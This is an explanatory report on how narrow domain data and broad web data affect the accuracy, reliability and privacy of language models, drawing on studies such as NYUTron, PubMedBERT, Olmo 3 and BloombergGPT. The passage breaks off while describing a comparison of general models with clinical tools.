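# Narrow and Broad Training Data: Effects on the Accuracy, Reliability and Privacy of AI Systems

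## What counts as narrow or broad training data?

A language model gets its abilities from a body of training text, called a corpus. Some developers gather a broad corpus from across the internet, others gather a narrow one from a single field, organisation or task, and many combine the two. A general model is trained on a broad corpus, mostly web text, and serves many uses. A specialised model is trained wholly or partly on a narrow corpus. The choice of corpus affects how often a model is right, how it fails, and how much confidential information it holds and can reveal.

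Hospitals face this choice when they want to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. A high readmission rate can bring financial penalties, and identifying the patients who need more support after discharge can lower it, according to *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (2024). A hospital could use a general model unchanged, adapt one with its own records, or train a model from scratch. NYU Langone, a New York health system with four hospitals and some 350 outpatient sites, trained one from scratch. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting model, NYUTron, which estimates the probability of readmission from each discharge note when the physician signs it.

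### How a developer builds the system

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The developer fixes the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, before training starts, and this step also depends on the data. The NYU team built a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens from the hospital's own notes, so that common clinical terms were more likely to stay as single tokens. NYUTron can process at most 512 tokens at once, or about 400 words of a clinical note.

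The model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. NYUTron has 109 million, and current general models have many billions. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the training software hides a token, the model assigns a probability to each candidate, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct token. Most chat models are trained to predict the next token in a passage, while NYUTron was trained to fill in blanks, with 15% of the tokens masked. Pretraining can use so much text because the hidden tokens serve as the answers, so nobody has to label anything. NYUTron's pretraining corpus held 7.25 million notes on 387,144 patients, about 4.1 billion words, and pretraining took three weeks on 24 graphics processors.

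Continued pretraining also trains a model on domain text, but it starts from pretrained weights. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) further trained general French and English models on up to 50 billion tokens of biomedical text. This takes far less compute than pretraining from scratch. However, the adapted model normally keeps the general model's vocabulary, and some researchers consider the mismatch between that vocabulary and the new field to be the method's main drawback.

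Fine-tuning comes later and is shorter, and its data are often labelled examples of the task. To predict readmission, the NYU team assembled 506,740 discharge notes and marked each one "readmitted" if the patient had a new admission note within 30 days. They replaced the part of the network that guessed masked words with one that chooses between two answers, then trained the whole network on the labels. One run took six hours on eight processors. Chat models go through a similar stage, with examples of good answers instead of yes-or-no labels.

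Retrieval happens only when the system is in use. Software finds relevant documents, such as the patient's earlier notes or the hospital's discharge policy, and gives them to the model with the question. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, as does zero-shot use, where the model is given a task without any training examples of it. Pretraining, continued pretraining and fine-tuning all change the weights. A hospital can quickly delete a document from a retrieval store, but text used in training may remain in the weights in a form the model can reproduce, which researchers call memorisation, and nobody can simply delete it.

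### Field, environment and purpose

Training data can be narrow in subject, source or purpose. Medical papers are narrow in subject. One hospital's notes are also narrow in source, since they reflect a particular staff, patient population and way of writing. Labelled examples of a single decision are narrow in purpose, since they prepare a model for one job.

These differences are easy to miss because all such data count as "medical". Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models*, reviewed 84 models built for medical records, 50 of them language models. Nearly all the language models drew on just two sources, PubMed and MIMIC-III. PubMed provided 16 million abstracts and 5 million full papers from biomedical researchers around the world. MIMIC-III provided about 2 million notes from the intensive care unit of one Boston hospital between 2001 and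 2012. A model can learn what sepsis is from PubMed, but little about how residents abbreviate it in their notes. MIMIC-III contains the abbreviations, but only those used in one unit, and it includes no treatment introduced after 2012. About half of the language models had never been tested on clinical notes.

A corpus can therefore be narrow in one respect and broad in another:

| Corpus | Field | Environment | Purpose |
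|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Any | Any public website | None in particular |
| PubMed | Biomedicine | Worldwide | None in particular |
| MIMIC-III notes | Intensive care | One Boston hospital | None in particular |
| NYUTron's pretraining notes | Medicine, across departments | One New York health system | None in particular |
| NYUTron's labelled discharge notes | Acute care | The same health system | One prediction |

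The NYU notes come from a single organisation but cover many kinds of document, including radiology reports and admission histories. A company's email archive would come from an even narrower environment but cover a broader range of fields. In some experiments, the NYU team narrowed its data further by training on notes from the Manhattan or the Brooklyn hospital alone. *ClinicalBERT* (2019), which introduced an early readmission model based on MIMIC-III, already advised hospitals to train on their own records because notes vary by institution and setting.

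### What a web corpus contains

Most broad corpora begin with data from Common Crawl, a foundation that copies web pages and lets anyone download them. Its October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) describes a crawl of similar size. That crawl reached 40.2 million hosts (roughly, websites) in two weeks, and 0.7 billion of the page addresses were new to the archive. The raw pages took up 85 tebibytes when compressed, and the plain text extracted from them took up less than 6.

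Developers pool many such crawls and then discard most of the documents. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data behind its Olmo models, which shows this process in unusual detail. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 104 crawls containing 252.6 billion documents. They filtered out spam, adult content, repetitive pages, pages of extreme length and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Two thirds of those were exact copies of others. Removing the copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion.

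The team then added other sources, bringing the final mixture to 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages made up 76% of it, academic PDFs 13.6%, computer code 6.9%, mathematical web pages 2.6%, research papers in their original typesetting code 0.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04%. Some corpora are larger. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that FineWeb, an English web corpus, has more than 18.5 trillion tokens, and the model in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) trained on 20.7 trillion tokens of web text, code, PDFs and machine-written text.

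The Olmo team chose the mix of topics in its corpus deliberately rather than sampling the web neutrally. It trained many small models on different proportions of topics, used the results to predict which mixture would score best, and ended up with a far larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web has. It also repeated the best-rated pages up to seven times. The corpus can contain private material even though it is public. When the team screened its academic PDFs for personal information in documents never meant for publication, such as bank statements, it removed 4.9% of the files remaining at that stage.

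*Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, 2026) points out that no later filter can recover a page that the crawler did not fetch. Patient records, internal contracts and classified files are not, or should not be, on the public web. A web corpus therefore has plenty of text about medicine but very little of the kind that a model must process to predict hospital readmissions. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspect that this is one reason why general models do poorly on such tasks without further training.

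### Four training designs

Developers can use narrow and broad data in several ways. The narrowest design is to pretrain on domain data only, as the NYU team did with NYUTron. PubMedBERT, a biomedical language model, was pretrained the same way on research papers. Another design mixes broad and narrow text from the start. Lang1, NYU's later family of models, was trained on 80 billion tokens of hospital text and 627 billion from the web. Continued pretraining uses broad text first and then narrow text. BioBERT, for instance, started as Google's general model BERT and was then trained on biomedical papers. The cheapest design is to fine-tune a general model on labelled examples of the task, with no other domain text.

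The other designs usually include fine-tuning too, at least where the system has to make one specific prediction. The designs differ in the text used to pretrain the model, before it is fine-tuned on labelled data. For hospitals with little computing power, Jiang, Liu and colleagues recommend locally fine-tuning a model that someone else has pretrained, preferably on a large amount of clinical text.

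Only the domain-only design excludes broad data, and it is uncommon. Most models that developers present as specialised were trained on a lot of general text, either because they started from a general model or because the developers mixed it in. GatorTron, a clinical model, was trained on notes from University of Florida Health as well as web text, Wikipedia and biomedical papers. General corpora also commonly include biomedical papers, as Touchent and de la Clergerie note, and Common Crawl now publishes topic labels that developers can use to extract medical pages from a general crawl. In practice, developers decide how much narrow data to add, at which stage, and what to leave out.

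### Accuracy, reliability and sensitivity

Accuracy is how often a model gets a task right, but it can be misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other. NYUTron ran on live discharges from January to April 2022, and 11.2% of the 29,286 discharges led to a readmission. A program that always predicted no readmission would have been right about 89% of the time while missing every readmission.

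Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose five patients go home and two return. The model had predicted risks of 0.80 and 0.40 for the two who returned, and 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for the other three. There are six ways to pair a patient who returned with one who did not. The patient at 0.80 outranks all three others, and the patient at 0.40 outranks two. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect ranking 100%.

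AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. If the model halved every risk estimate, its AUROC would not change, although the estimates would be wrong. AUROC also does not show how many false alarms a hospital would receive. In the live trial, NYUTron had an AUROC of 78.7%. At the threshold the team chose, it caught 82% of the readmissions, but only about one in five of its warnings was correct. That works out to about 13,000 warnings, covering nearly half of all discharges.

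Reliability is whether a model stays accurate when conditions change, and whether users can tell when it is likely to be wrong. NYUTron's AUROC for predicting readmission fell from 84.1% on notes from the same years as its training data to 80.2% on notes from the following months. Reliability also covers calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and results. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk of readmission, about 30 of them will be readmitted. For models that write text, reliability also covers hallucination, which means fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the sources.

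Sensitivity here means how much confidential, personal or secret information a system holds or can reveal. (In medical statistics, it means the share of true cases that a test catches.) NYUTron's training notes still contained identifying details, so the model would rank high on sensitivity regardless of how accurate its predictions were.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test of what training data contributes changes only the corpus and keeps the model size, the amount of computation and the starting model the same. Larger models tend to do better whatever they train on, and models that train for longer also tend to do better, up to a point. If one model started from a stronger base than the other, part of the difference in their performance comes from the base.

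Ettinger and colleagues ran small tests of this kind while building Olmo 3. They continued training an existing model on 5 billion tokens from a candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text. For comparison, they trained the same model on 10 billion tokens of web text alone, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the candidate data.

Few published comparisons are this well controlled, largely because pretraining is expensive and researchers download most of the models they compare against already trained. NYUTron, for example, reached an AUROC of 79.9% on later notes after full fine-tuning, two to three points above models pretrained on web text and biomedical papers. Those models had the same basic design as NYUTron, but the team had no control over how long they had been trained. GatorTron, which was pretrained on a mixture of web, scientific and clinical text, scored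 80.1%. It differed from NYUTron in size, and its developers had removed identifying details from its notes. The small gap between the two is within the variation from run to run, and even a larger gap would be weak evidence about the effect of the data.

Holding computation fixed also raises a difficulty, because narrow corpora are usually small and have to be repeated. NYUTron went through its notes 96 times. A general model with the same computation could have used fresh text, which is more useful because the returns on repetition fall quickly. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) compared models that had used similar amounts of computation and found that the clinical ones performed better than the general ones. This is evidence about which text improves a model more for a given amount of computation. But a hospital choosing a system can use general models trained with far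 more computation than it could pay for, and it has good reason to take that advantage into account. Tests of finished products are closer to the hospital's choice, but they measure the combined effect of the training data, retrieval, instructions and everything else the vendor has added.

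## How does the choice of data affect accuracy?

Narrow training data usually makes a model more accurate on tasks that resemble the data, but the gain ranges from nothing to more than ten points. The size of the gain depends on how much the field differs from the model's existing training data, how much narrow text is available, how large the model is, and when the developer adds the text. There is much stronger evidence for adding narrow data to broad data than for training on narrow data alone.

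### Match between training and use

Pretraining adjusts a model to predict the text in its training corpus, so the model does best on text that resembles that corpus. Researchers measure how well it predicts text with a number called the loss. For each hidden token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 25% gives 1.39, so a lower loss means a better prediction. The test loss is the average loss over documents held back from training.

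Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, started with RoBERTa, a general model trained on 160 gigabytes of English text. They continued its pretraining separately on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews. On biomedical papers the loss fell from 1.32 to 0.99, meaning the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 27% to 37%. On news the loss rose slightly, from 1.08 to 1.16. RoBERTa's corpus already contained a lot of news, so there was little left to gain.

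The team then fine-tuned the models on two classification tasks per field. As a control, it also fine-tuned models that had continued pretraining on an unrelated field, such as Amazon reviews for the biomedical tasks. The scores are F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms and run up to 100:

| Field | Task | RoBERTa | With text from the same field | With text from an unrelated field |
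|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | Relations between chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Biomedicine | Roles of sentences in abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Computer science | Purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Computer science | Relations between concepts | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| News | Partisan articles | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| News | Topic | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Reviews | Helpfulness | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
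| Reviews | Opinion of a film | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

In the control, extra training on text from an unrelated field lowered the score on five tasks and raised it on only two, so the gains did not come from extra training alone. The largest changes are also the least certain because their test sets are small, with 139 examples for the citation task and 65 for the partisanship task.

An even closer match between the training data and the task can make up for a much smaller corpus. In another experiment, Gururangan and colleagues continued pretraining for 100 passes over only the task's own training texts, without the labels. This took far less computation than training on text from the whole field, and it gave better results on five of the eight tasks. Doing both kinds of training gave the best score on seven. Because accuracy depends on how closely the training data resemble the task, it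 can drop when the data in use differ from the training data. This difference is called distribution shift.

### Vocabulary

A common method for building a vocabulary starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of pieces that most often occurs together in the corpus, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, and rarer words are split into several pieces.

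BERT's vocabulary came from Wikipedia and books. It has whole tokens for "diabetes" and "insulin", but it splits "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, into "na", "lo", "xon" and "e", and "acetyltransferase", a type of enzyme, into seven pieces. A vocabulary built from PubMed abstracts keeps both words whole. Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, use these examples to show what a specialised model inherits when it starts from a general one.

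The fragments have no medical meaning individually, so the model must use some of its weights to learn what they mean in combination. Splitting words also makes texts longer in tokens. In BioASQ, a set of yes-no questions that each come with a passage from a biomedical abstract, the average input was 702 tokens with BERT's vocabulary and 541 with the PubMed one. The models could read only 512 tokens, so the researchers had to cut off more of the passage when they used BERT's vocabulary.

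### Capacity and transfer between fields

A model has a fixed number of weights, which it must use to learn from everything in its corpus. Gu and colleagues, who worked with models of about 100 million parameters, argued that general text might take up capacity that a biomedical model needs. They also argued that continued pretraining might not fully correct poor starting weights, because training changes them in small steps.

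Transfer occurs when training on one kind of text changes accuracy on another. It tends to help when the target field has little text and the other text is closely related to it. Gu and colleagues argued that biomedicine met neither condition, since PubMed had more than 30 million abstracts and most general text is quite unlike them. They therefore expected negative transfer, where the other text lowers accuracy. The table above shows both helpful and negative transfer. Amazon reviews made RoBERTa worse at finding relations between chemicals and proteins, but news made it slightly better at the computer science tasks.

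Transfer can also work better in one direction than in the other. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small models with 40 to 120 million parameters. They tuned the activation functions, which are simple curves that transform numbers inside the network, to one dataset. They then froze these curves and trained new models with them on other datasets. Curves tuned to ordinary language also worked well for computer code and matched the standard design on mathematics questions. Curves tuned to mathematics did worse than the standard design on language and code. The team transferred only 128 numbers and retrained everything else, so this is evidence about network design more than about training text. It suggests that a good design for a varied field like language carries over better than one for a narrow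 field.

### The case for biomedical text alone

To test their argument, Gu and colleagues trained PubMedBERT from random weights on 14 million PubMed abstracts, with a vocabulary drawn from the same abstracts. They fine-tuned it and other models in the same way, then compared them on BLURB, a benchmark they assembled from 13 biomedical datasets. PubMedBERT scored 81.16, BioBERT (BERT trained further on PubMed) scored 80.34, and BERT itself scored 76.11. RoBERTa scored only 76.46, although its corpus was more than seven times as large as PubMedBERT's.

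The team also varied the ingredients separately. The computation in this table is relative to the full PubMedBERT run:

| General text first | Vocabulary | Computation on general text | Computation on PubMed | BLURB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (BioBERT) | General | Half | Half | 80.34 |
| Yes | PubMed | Half | Half | 80.03 |
| No | PubMed | None | Half | 80.23 |
| No (PubMedBERT) | PubMed | None | All | 81.16 |

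The model that skipped general text and trained for half as long did as well as the one that trained on general text first. General pretraining therefore added nothing for a small model with plenty of text from the right field. The PubMed vocabulary did not help by itself either, since the second model scored no higher than BioBERT. Scores rose when the team used all the computation to train on PubMed.

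Harm from general text is harder to show. PubMedBERT led BioBERT by 0.82 points on BLURB, which gives equal weight to six types of task. More than half of that lead comes from one type, judging how similar two sentences are, which has a test set of 20 sentence pairs. BioBERT was ahead on PubMedQA, a set of research questions, by 60.24 to 55.84, though scores on that set also vary a lot between runs.

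Adding text from a related source did not reliably improve the score. Adding full papers increased the corpus from about 3 billion words to 16.8 billion, but the score fell to 81.01 and rose to 81.50 only after 60% more training. ClinicalBERT, which started as BioBERT and was trained further on hospital notes, scored 77.29, three points below BioBERT. BLURB contains tasks based on PubMed but none based on hospital notes, so the notes were a poor match even though they were medical.

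### What changed as models grew

General models have since become larger, and their training data now includes much of the public text from professional fields. Newer models can also read longer documents. Touchent and de la Clergerie compared PubMedBERT with ModernBERT, a newer general model that reads up to 8,192 tokens. PubMedBERT still averaged higher on 11 English biomedical tasks, with 77.0 against 74.9, and did particularly well at finding diseases and anatomical terms in short passages. On a task that requires reading long clinical documents, PubMedBERT scored 52.0 and ModernBERT scored only 48.4, so reading more of the document was not enough by itself. ModernBERT's score rose to about 61 after continued pretraining on biomedical text.

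Touchent and de la Clergerie suspect that adaptation helps more when the original corpus contained no text from the target field. Their French base model had been trained on no biomedical sources, and their best recipe raised its average on French tasks by 4.9 points. The English model gained 2.9 points with a similar amount of training. But with standard continued pretraining, the gains were almost equal, at 2.2 and 2.4 points, so the effect may be specific to their recipe.

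The clearest sign of diminishing gains comes from software engineering. In *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, Peña and Herbold (2026) collected 18.5 billion tokens of bug reports, forum posts and similar text, with the code masked out. They continued the pretraining of 16 models, from 108 million to 7.2 billion parameters, on 3.3 billion of these tokens, then fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks, such as deciding whether a report describes a bug. The average gain was 1.9 points. Some older models gained much more, including 9.4 points for the larger RoBERTa, which had started with the lowest score. Meta's newer Llama 3.2 models, with about 1 and 3 billion parameters, did not improve.

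Peña and Herbold attribute the pattern to modern web corpora, which already contain plenty of text from sites like GitHub and Stack Overflow. Model size alone does not explain it, since StarCoder2 7B, one of the largest models in the experiment, gained 7.3 points. Its developers had trained it mostly on code, so it had more to learn from ordinary prose about software. By the same reasoning, a large model should still learn something new from private records, because they are not on the web.

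### Overfitting on small datasets

Developers usually train a model on a small dataset several times over. Each pass helps the model learn patterns that recur throughout the field, but it also makes the model fit chance details of those particular documents. Overfitting begins when the second effect outweighs the first, and the test loss rises while the training loss keeps falling. Repetition also makes the model more likely to memorise its training data.

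Larger models can gain more from a small dataset but also overfit to it sooner. *Technical Report* (2025) describes continued pretraining on code in Q, a specialised programming language. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters overfitted clearly after several hundred training steps, while those with 1.5 and 3 billion showed little or no overfitting. The larger models still improved more at solving programming problems. Developers can limit overfitting by checking the test loss during training and stopping when it starts to rise.

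When developers add a narrow dataset to a broad corpus, its share shrinks if only the rest of the corpus grows. Below a certain share, a model may fail to learn the facts in the narrow dataset. Repeating the narrow data restores its share. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) mixed one narrow dataset at a time with fresh web text to find the best number of passes over the narrow data. Test loss was lowest after three to four passes for medical text and Wikipedia, four to five for code, and five to six for mathematics.

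Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how predictable each kind of text is. Predictable text has less noise to fit, so a model can train on it more times before overfitting. Across their experiments, the best number of passes was higher where the test loss was lower, with a correlation of −0.94. The best number also rose slightly with model size if the total amount of training text grew in proportion, but larger models overfitted sooner when the total stayed fixed.

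Repeated text was never quite as good as new text. For mathematics, four passes through a dataset worked almost as well as one pass through a dataset four times as large, but for Wikipedia, results worsened sharply after two passes.

### Forgetting general knowledge

Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold a model's general abilities. If the new data do not exercise those abilities, the model can lose them, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) notes that earlier experiments found substantial forgetting under some conditions, while under others, further training on text prediction preserved old knowledge better than training on labelled answers did.

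Peña and Herbold measured forgetting with SuperGLUE, a set of general language tests. On average, continued pretraining on software text left the score unchanged, but individual models differed widely. The larger ModernBERT scored 67.9 before this training, 69.0 after 2.9 billion tokens of software text, and 62.3 after 3.3 billion. The team had the resources for only one run per model, so the drop might be an accident of that run, but an unchanged average can hide large losses in individual models.

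The usual remedy is replay, which means mixing general text back in while the model trains on narrow data. Developers have mainly used it to protect general abilities, but Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that it can also improve performance on the narrow task. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which 4 million came from the target field. Without replay, fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same test loss for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code.

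A likely reason is that general text keeps the model from fitting the small dataset too closely. Replay also helped a model with 8 billion parameters, improving its success at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and its accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Replay helped most when pretraining had included little of the target data. In the code experiment, it no longer helped when three quarters of the target data had appeared in pretraining.

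### Mixing in narrow data from the start

Most organisations use their own data only for fine-tuning, because someone else has already pretrained the model. In March 2026, researchers tested whether narrow data would help more if it were also included in pretraining. They assembled three datasets of about 300 million tokens each: MusicPile, largely music written as text; ChemPile, on chemistry; and ProofPile, on mathematical proofs. They then pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. They trained some models on general text alone and gave the others a mix in which one of the narrow datasets made up 0.1% to 5% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned every model on the narrow dataset and kept the version with the lowest test loss.

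A simple formula gives the number of passes through the narrow dataset during pretraining:

E = T × w / D

The model makes wT/D passes over the narrow dataset, where T is the total number of training tokens, w is the share that comes from the narrow dataset, and D is the size of that dataset in tokens. If T is 200 billion, w is 5% and D is 300 million, the model trains on 10 billion narrow tokens, or about 33 passes over the dataset.

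Early mixing helped in all three fields. The table compares the mixed models with models that received the narrow data only in fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Reduction in test loss | Pretraining needed to match 200 billion general tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicPile | 2.0% | 114 billion tokens | 81% |
| ProofPile | 1.5% | 128 billion tokens | 133% |
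| ChemPile | 0.8% | 143 billion tokens | 23% |

The last column shows how much of the gap to a larger model early mixing closed. The team pretrained this larger model, which has 3 billion parameters, on general text and fine-tuned it on the same narrow data. At 100%, the smaller mixed model would match the larger one, and only the ProofPile model outperformed it. Accuracy rose by up to six percentage points on mathematics problems and up to four on music theory questions, although the reductions in loss look small. The mixed models also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning, because they started closer to the target and needed less adjustment.

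Thirty-three passes are far more than the three to six that Li and colleagues found best. The amount of general text mixed in may explain much of the difference. In the March runs with 33 passes, 95% of the pretraining tokens were general, which limited how closely the model could fit the narrow ones. During fine-tuning, when all the text was narrow, the test loss began to rise after about five passes. Li and colleagues used narrow datasets that made up 2.5% to 10% of the training budget before any repetition, so seven passes could fill up to 70% of it. The two teams also trained their models differently, and neither result establishes a number of passes that is safe in every case.

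#### The overfitting law

To predict when repetition would start to hurt, the March team split the test loss into the training loss and the gap between training and test loss:

test loss = (C + A × T^−a) + B × T^b

The part in brackets is the training loss, which falls towards a floor, C, as the number of training tokens grows. The last term is the gap, which keeps widening. The exponents a and b are positive here, and both rise with the share of narrow data. A larger share therefore speeds up both learning and overfitting.

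Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. Let T be in billions of tokens, with C = 1.5, A = 1, a = 0.5, B = 0.01 and b = 0.6:

| Training tokens | Training loss | Gap | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.82 | 0.04 | 1.86 |
| 60 billion | 1.63 | 0.12 | 1.75 |
| 200 billion | 1.57 | 0.24 | 1.81 |

The test loss falls at first because the training loss drops faster than the gap between the two widens. After about 60 billion tokens, the gap widens faster than the training loss drops, so more training makes the model worse on new text.

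The team fitted the law to music runs with shares of up to 5%, and it correctly predicted that a run at 10% would begin to overfit at around 70 billion tokens, or 23 passes. The best share therefore depends on the length of training. A share of 10% worked best below 30 billion tokens, 5% from there to 240 billion, and 2% beyond that.

#### When early mixing does not help

Very small datasets gain little from early mixing. When MusicPile was cut to 30 million or 3 million tokens, the benefit shrank in runs of 120 billion tokens or more, and sometimes became a loss. Even at a share of 0.1%, a run of 200 billion tokens repeats the 3-million-token dataset 67 times. The 30-million-token dataset worked better when the model was pretrained on general text for 180 billion tokens and the music was mixed in at 1% over the last 20 billion, or about seven passes. With the same schedule, the model still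 overfitted to the 3-million-token dataset.

Early mixing also matters less if the general corpus already covers the field. In a test on English-to-Japanese translation, adding translated sentences early reduced the test loss by about 5% when Japanese made up 0.1% of the other pretraining text, and by about 2% when it made up 10%.

Cost rules out the method for many organisations. Pretraining the smaller model costs more than fine-tuning an existing larger one, and the team estimated that the smaller model's lower running costs would make up the difference only after about a trillion tokens of use. At NYUTron's input length, that is about 2 billion discharge notes. The larger model in the experiment had also trained on only 200 billion tokens, whereas the general models that a hospital can download have often trained on trillions, so the experiment does not show that a small model trained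 on mixed data would beat one of those.

### Is less broad data better?

PubMedBERT is the best evidence that a developer can leave out broad data, but it was a small model in a field with billions of words of public text. Peña and Herbold tried the same approach with software text, training 12 of their models from random weights. After training on 3.3 billion tokens, these models scored on average 9.4 points lower than the original general models. Two of the runs failed almost completely, and without them the average gap is about 3.5 points. The comparison may also be unfair to the narrow models, because the team used the same low learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, for new and existing models.

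With a larger amount of narrow text, the deficit nearly disappeared for the smallest models. The smaller RoBERTa design, trained from scratch on 11.7 billion tokens of software text, scored 73.3 on the software tasks, against 71.1 for the original RoBERTa. But leaving out broad data brought no advantage, even on those tasks. The original, further pretrained on the same amount of software text, scored 73.5 and kept most of its general ability, with 63.6 on SuperGLUE against 53.6 for the model trained from scratch.

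The other experiments favour combining the two kinds of data. Gururangan and colleagues added narrow text to a general model, Kotha and Liang improved performance on narrow tasks by putting general text back, and every mixed model in the March 2026 experiment was pretrained on text that was at least 90% general. Few organisations have enough text of their own to do without general text. A company with 300 million tokens would have to repeat them 11 times to reach 3.3 billion, which was still too few for most of Peña and Herbold's models.

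Adding more broad data eventually stops improving accuracy. *EvoLM* (2025) tested models that received different amounts of general pretraining before training on a specific field. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the benefit levelled off at roughly 80 to 160 billion general tokens, and more sometimes lowered accuracy on the later tasks. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to stop general pretraining once the benefit levels off and use the remaining computation for narrow data or a larger model.

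## Do models built for a profession know it better than general models?

Models built for a profession usually do not know it better than a strong general model. On exam questions and questions from working professionals, the best general models now match or beat most models built for finance, medicine or law. Further training on professional text can still improve a strong general model, but most of the improvement developers have measured is in professional tasks such as drafting and research, with less evidence of added knowledge. Some of the evidence comes from commercial products, which differ in their search tools and instructions as well as their training.

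### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Bloomberg, a financial data company, built one of the best-known specialised models. In *BloombergGPT* (2023), Wu, Irsoy and colleagues trained a model with 50 billion parameters from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. The financial text came from web pages, news, company filings, press releases and Bloomberg's own articles. The general text came from public collections such as Wikipedia and filtered web crawls.

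The team compared BloombergGPT with three general models that anyone could download at the time. BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 on five public financial tasks. The best of the three, BLOOM, averaged 54.4, although it had more than three times as many parameters as BloombergGPT.

OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks before Bloomberg published these results. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports GPT-4's results on several of the same tasks. On questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 answered 76% correctly and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 was also better at judging the sentiment of financial news. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, organisations and places in loan agreements, with an F1 score of 61 against GPT-4's 57.

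The financial text may still have helped. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, which Bloomberg had not done with its model, and GPT-4 may have seen the public test questions during training. The Bloomberg team also did not train a second model of the same size on general text alone, so its results do not show how much the financial half contributed. Within weeks, though, a bank choosing between the two would have found the general model better at most of these tasks.

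### Medical models and the general models behind them

Comparing a specialised model with the general model it was built from gives a clearer answer. Both have the same size, design and general pretraining, so any difference in their scores must come from the added training or from chance. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) tested seven medical language models this way in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. The models' developers had adapted general models such as Llama and Mistral, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, mostly using public biomedical text.

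The team also chose the best prompt for each model separately, since wording that suits one model can work poorly for another, and counted a win only when chance was unlikely to explain the difference. The models answered medical questions, many of them from licensing exams, after reading three solved examples. The medical model was significantly better than its base in 12.1% of the comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%. The other 49.8% were ties.

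Developers of medical models had often reported clear gains, but some had compared their model with an unrelated general one or used a prompt that suited their own model. When Jeong and colleagues relaxed their precautions, the medical models looked considerably better.

A likely reason for the weak results is that the base models had already trained on much of the same public text. Peña and Herbold gave the same explanation for the newer Llama models' lack of improvement in software engineering. The weak results are compatible with PubMedBERT's success because PubMedBERT was a small model that its developers fine-tuned on labelled examples of each task, whereas Jeong and colleagues tested much larger models using only prompts.

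### Clinical products against general models

Most doctors who use a specialised system use a commercial product, such as OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI. Both answer clinical questions with a language model that looks up medical references. OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of physicians use its product (Spichak, 2026, in *Generalist Versus Specialist*).

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh et al., December 2025) reported that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently did better than both clinical tools on 1,000 public test items. Reviewers for *Nature Medicine* asked for stronger evidence. The team switched to newer general models and recruited clinicians to judge the answers, and the journal published the revised study in June 2026. The *Peer Review File* contains the reviewers' reports, the authors' replies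 and the main clinical results.

The final study compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with the two products in three stages:

- **MedQA:** The systems answered 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and the team scored them against an answer key.
- **HealthBench:** The systems responded to 500 health prompts from a benchmark made by OpenAI. Three general models graded each response against criteria written by physicians, and the majority decided.
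- **Real Clinical Queries:** The systems answered 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT during their work. Twelve US clinicians judged the answers without knowing which system had written them.

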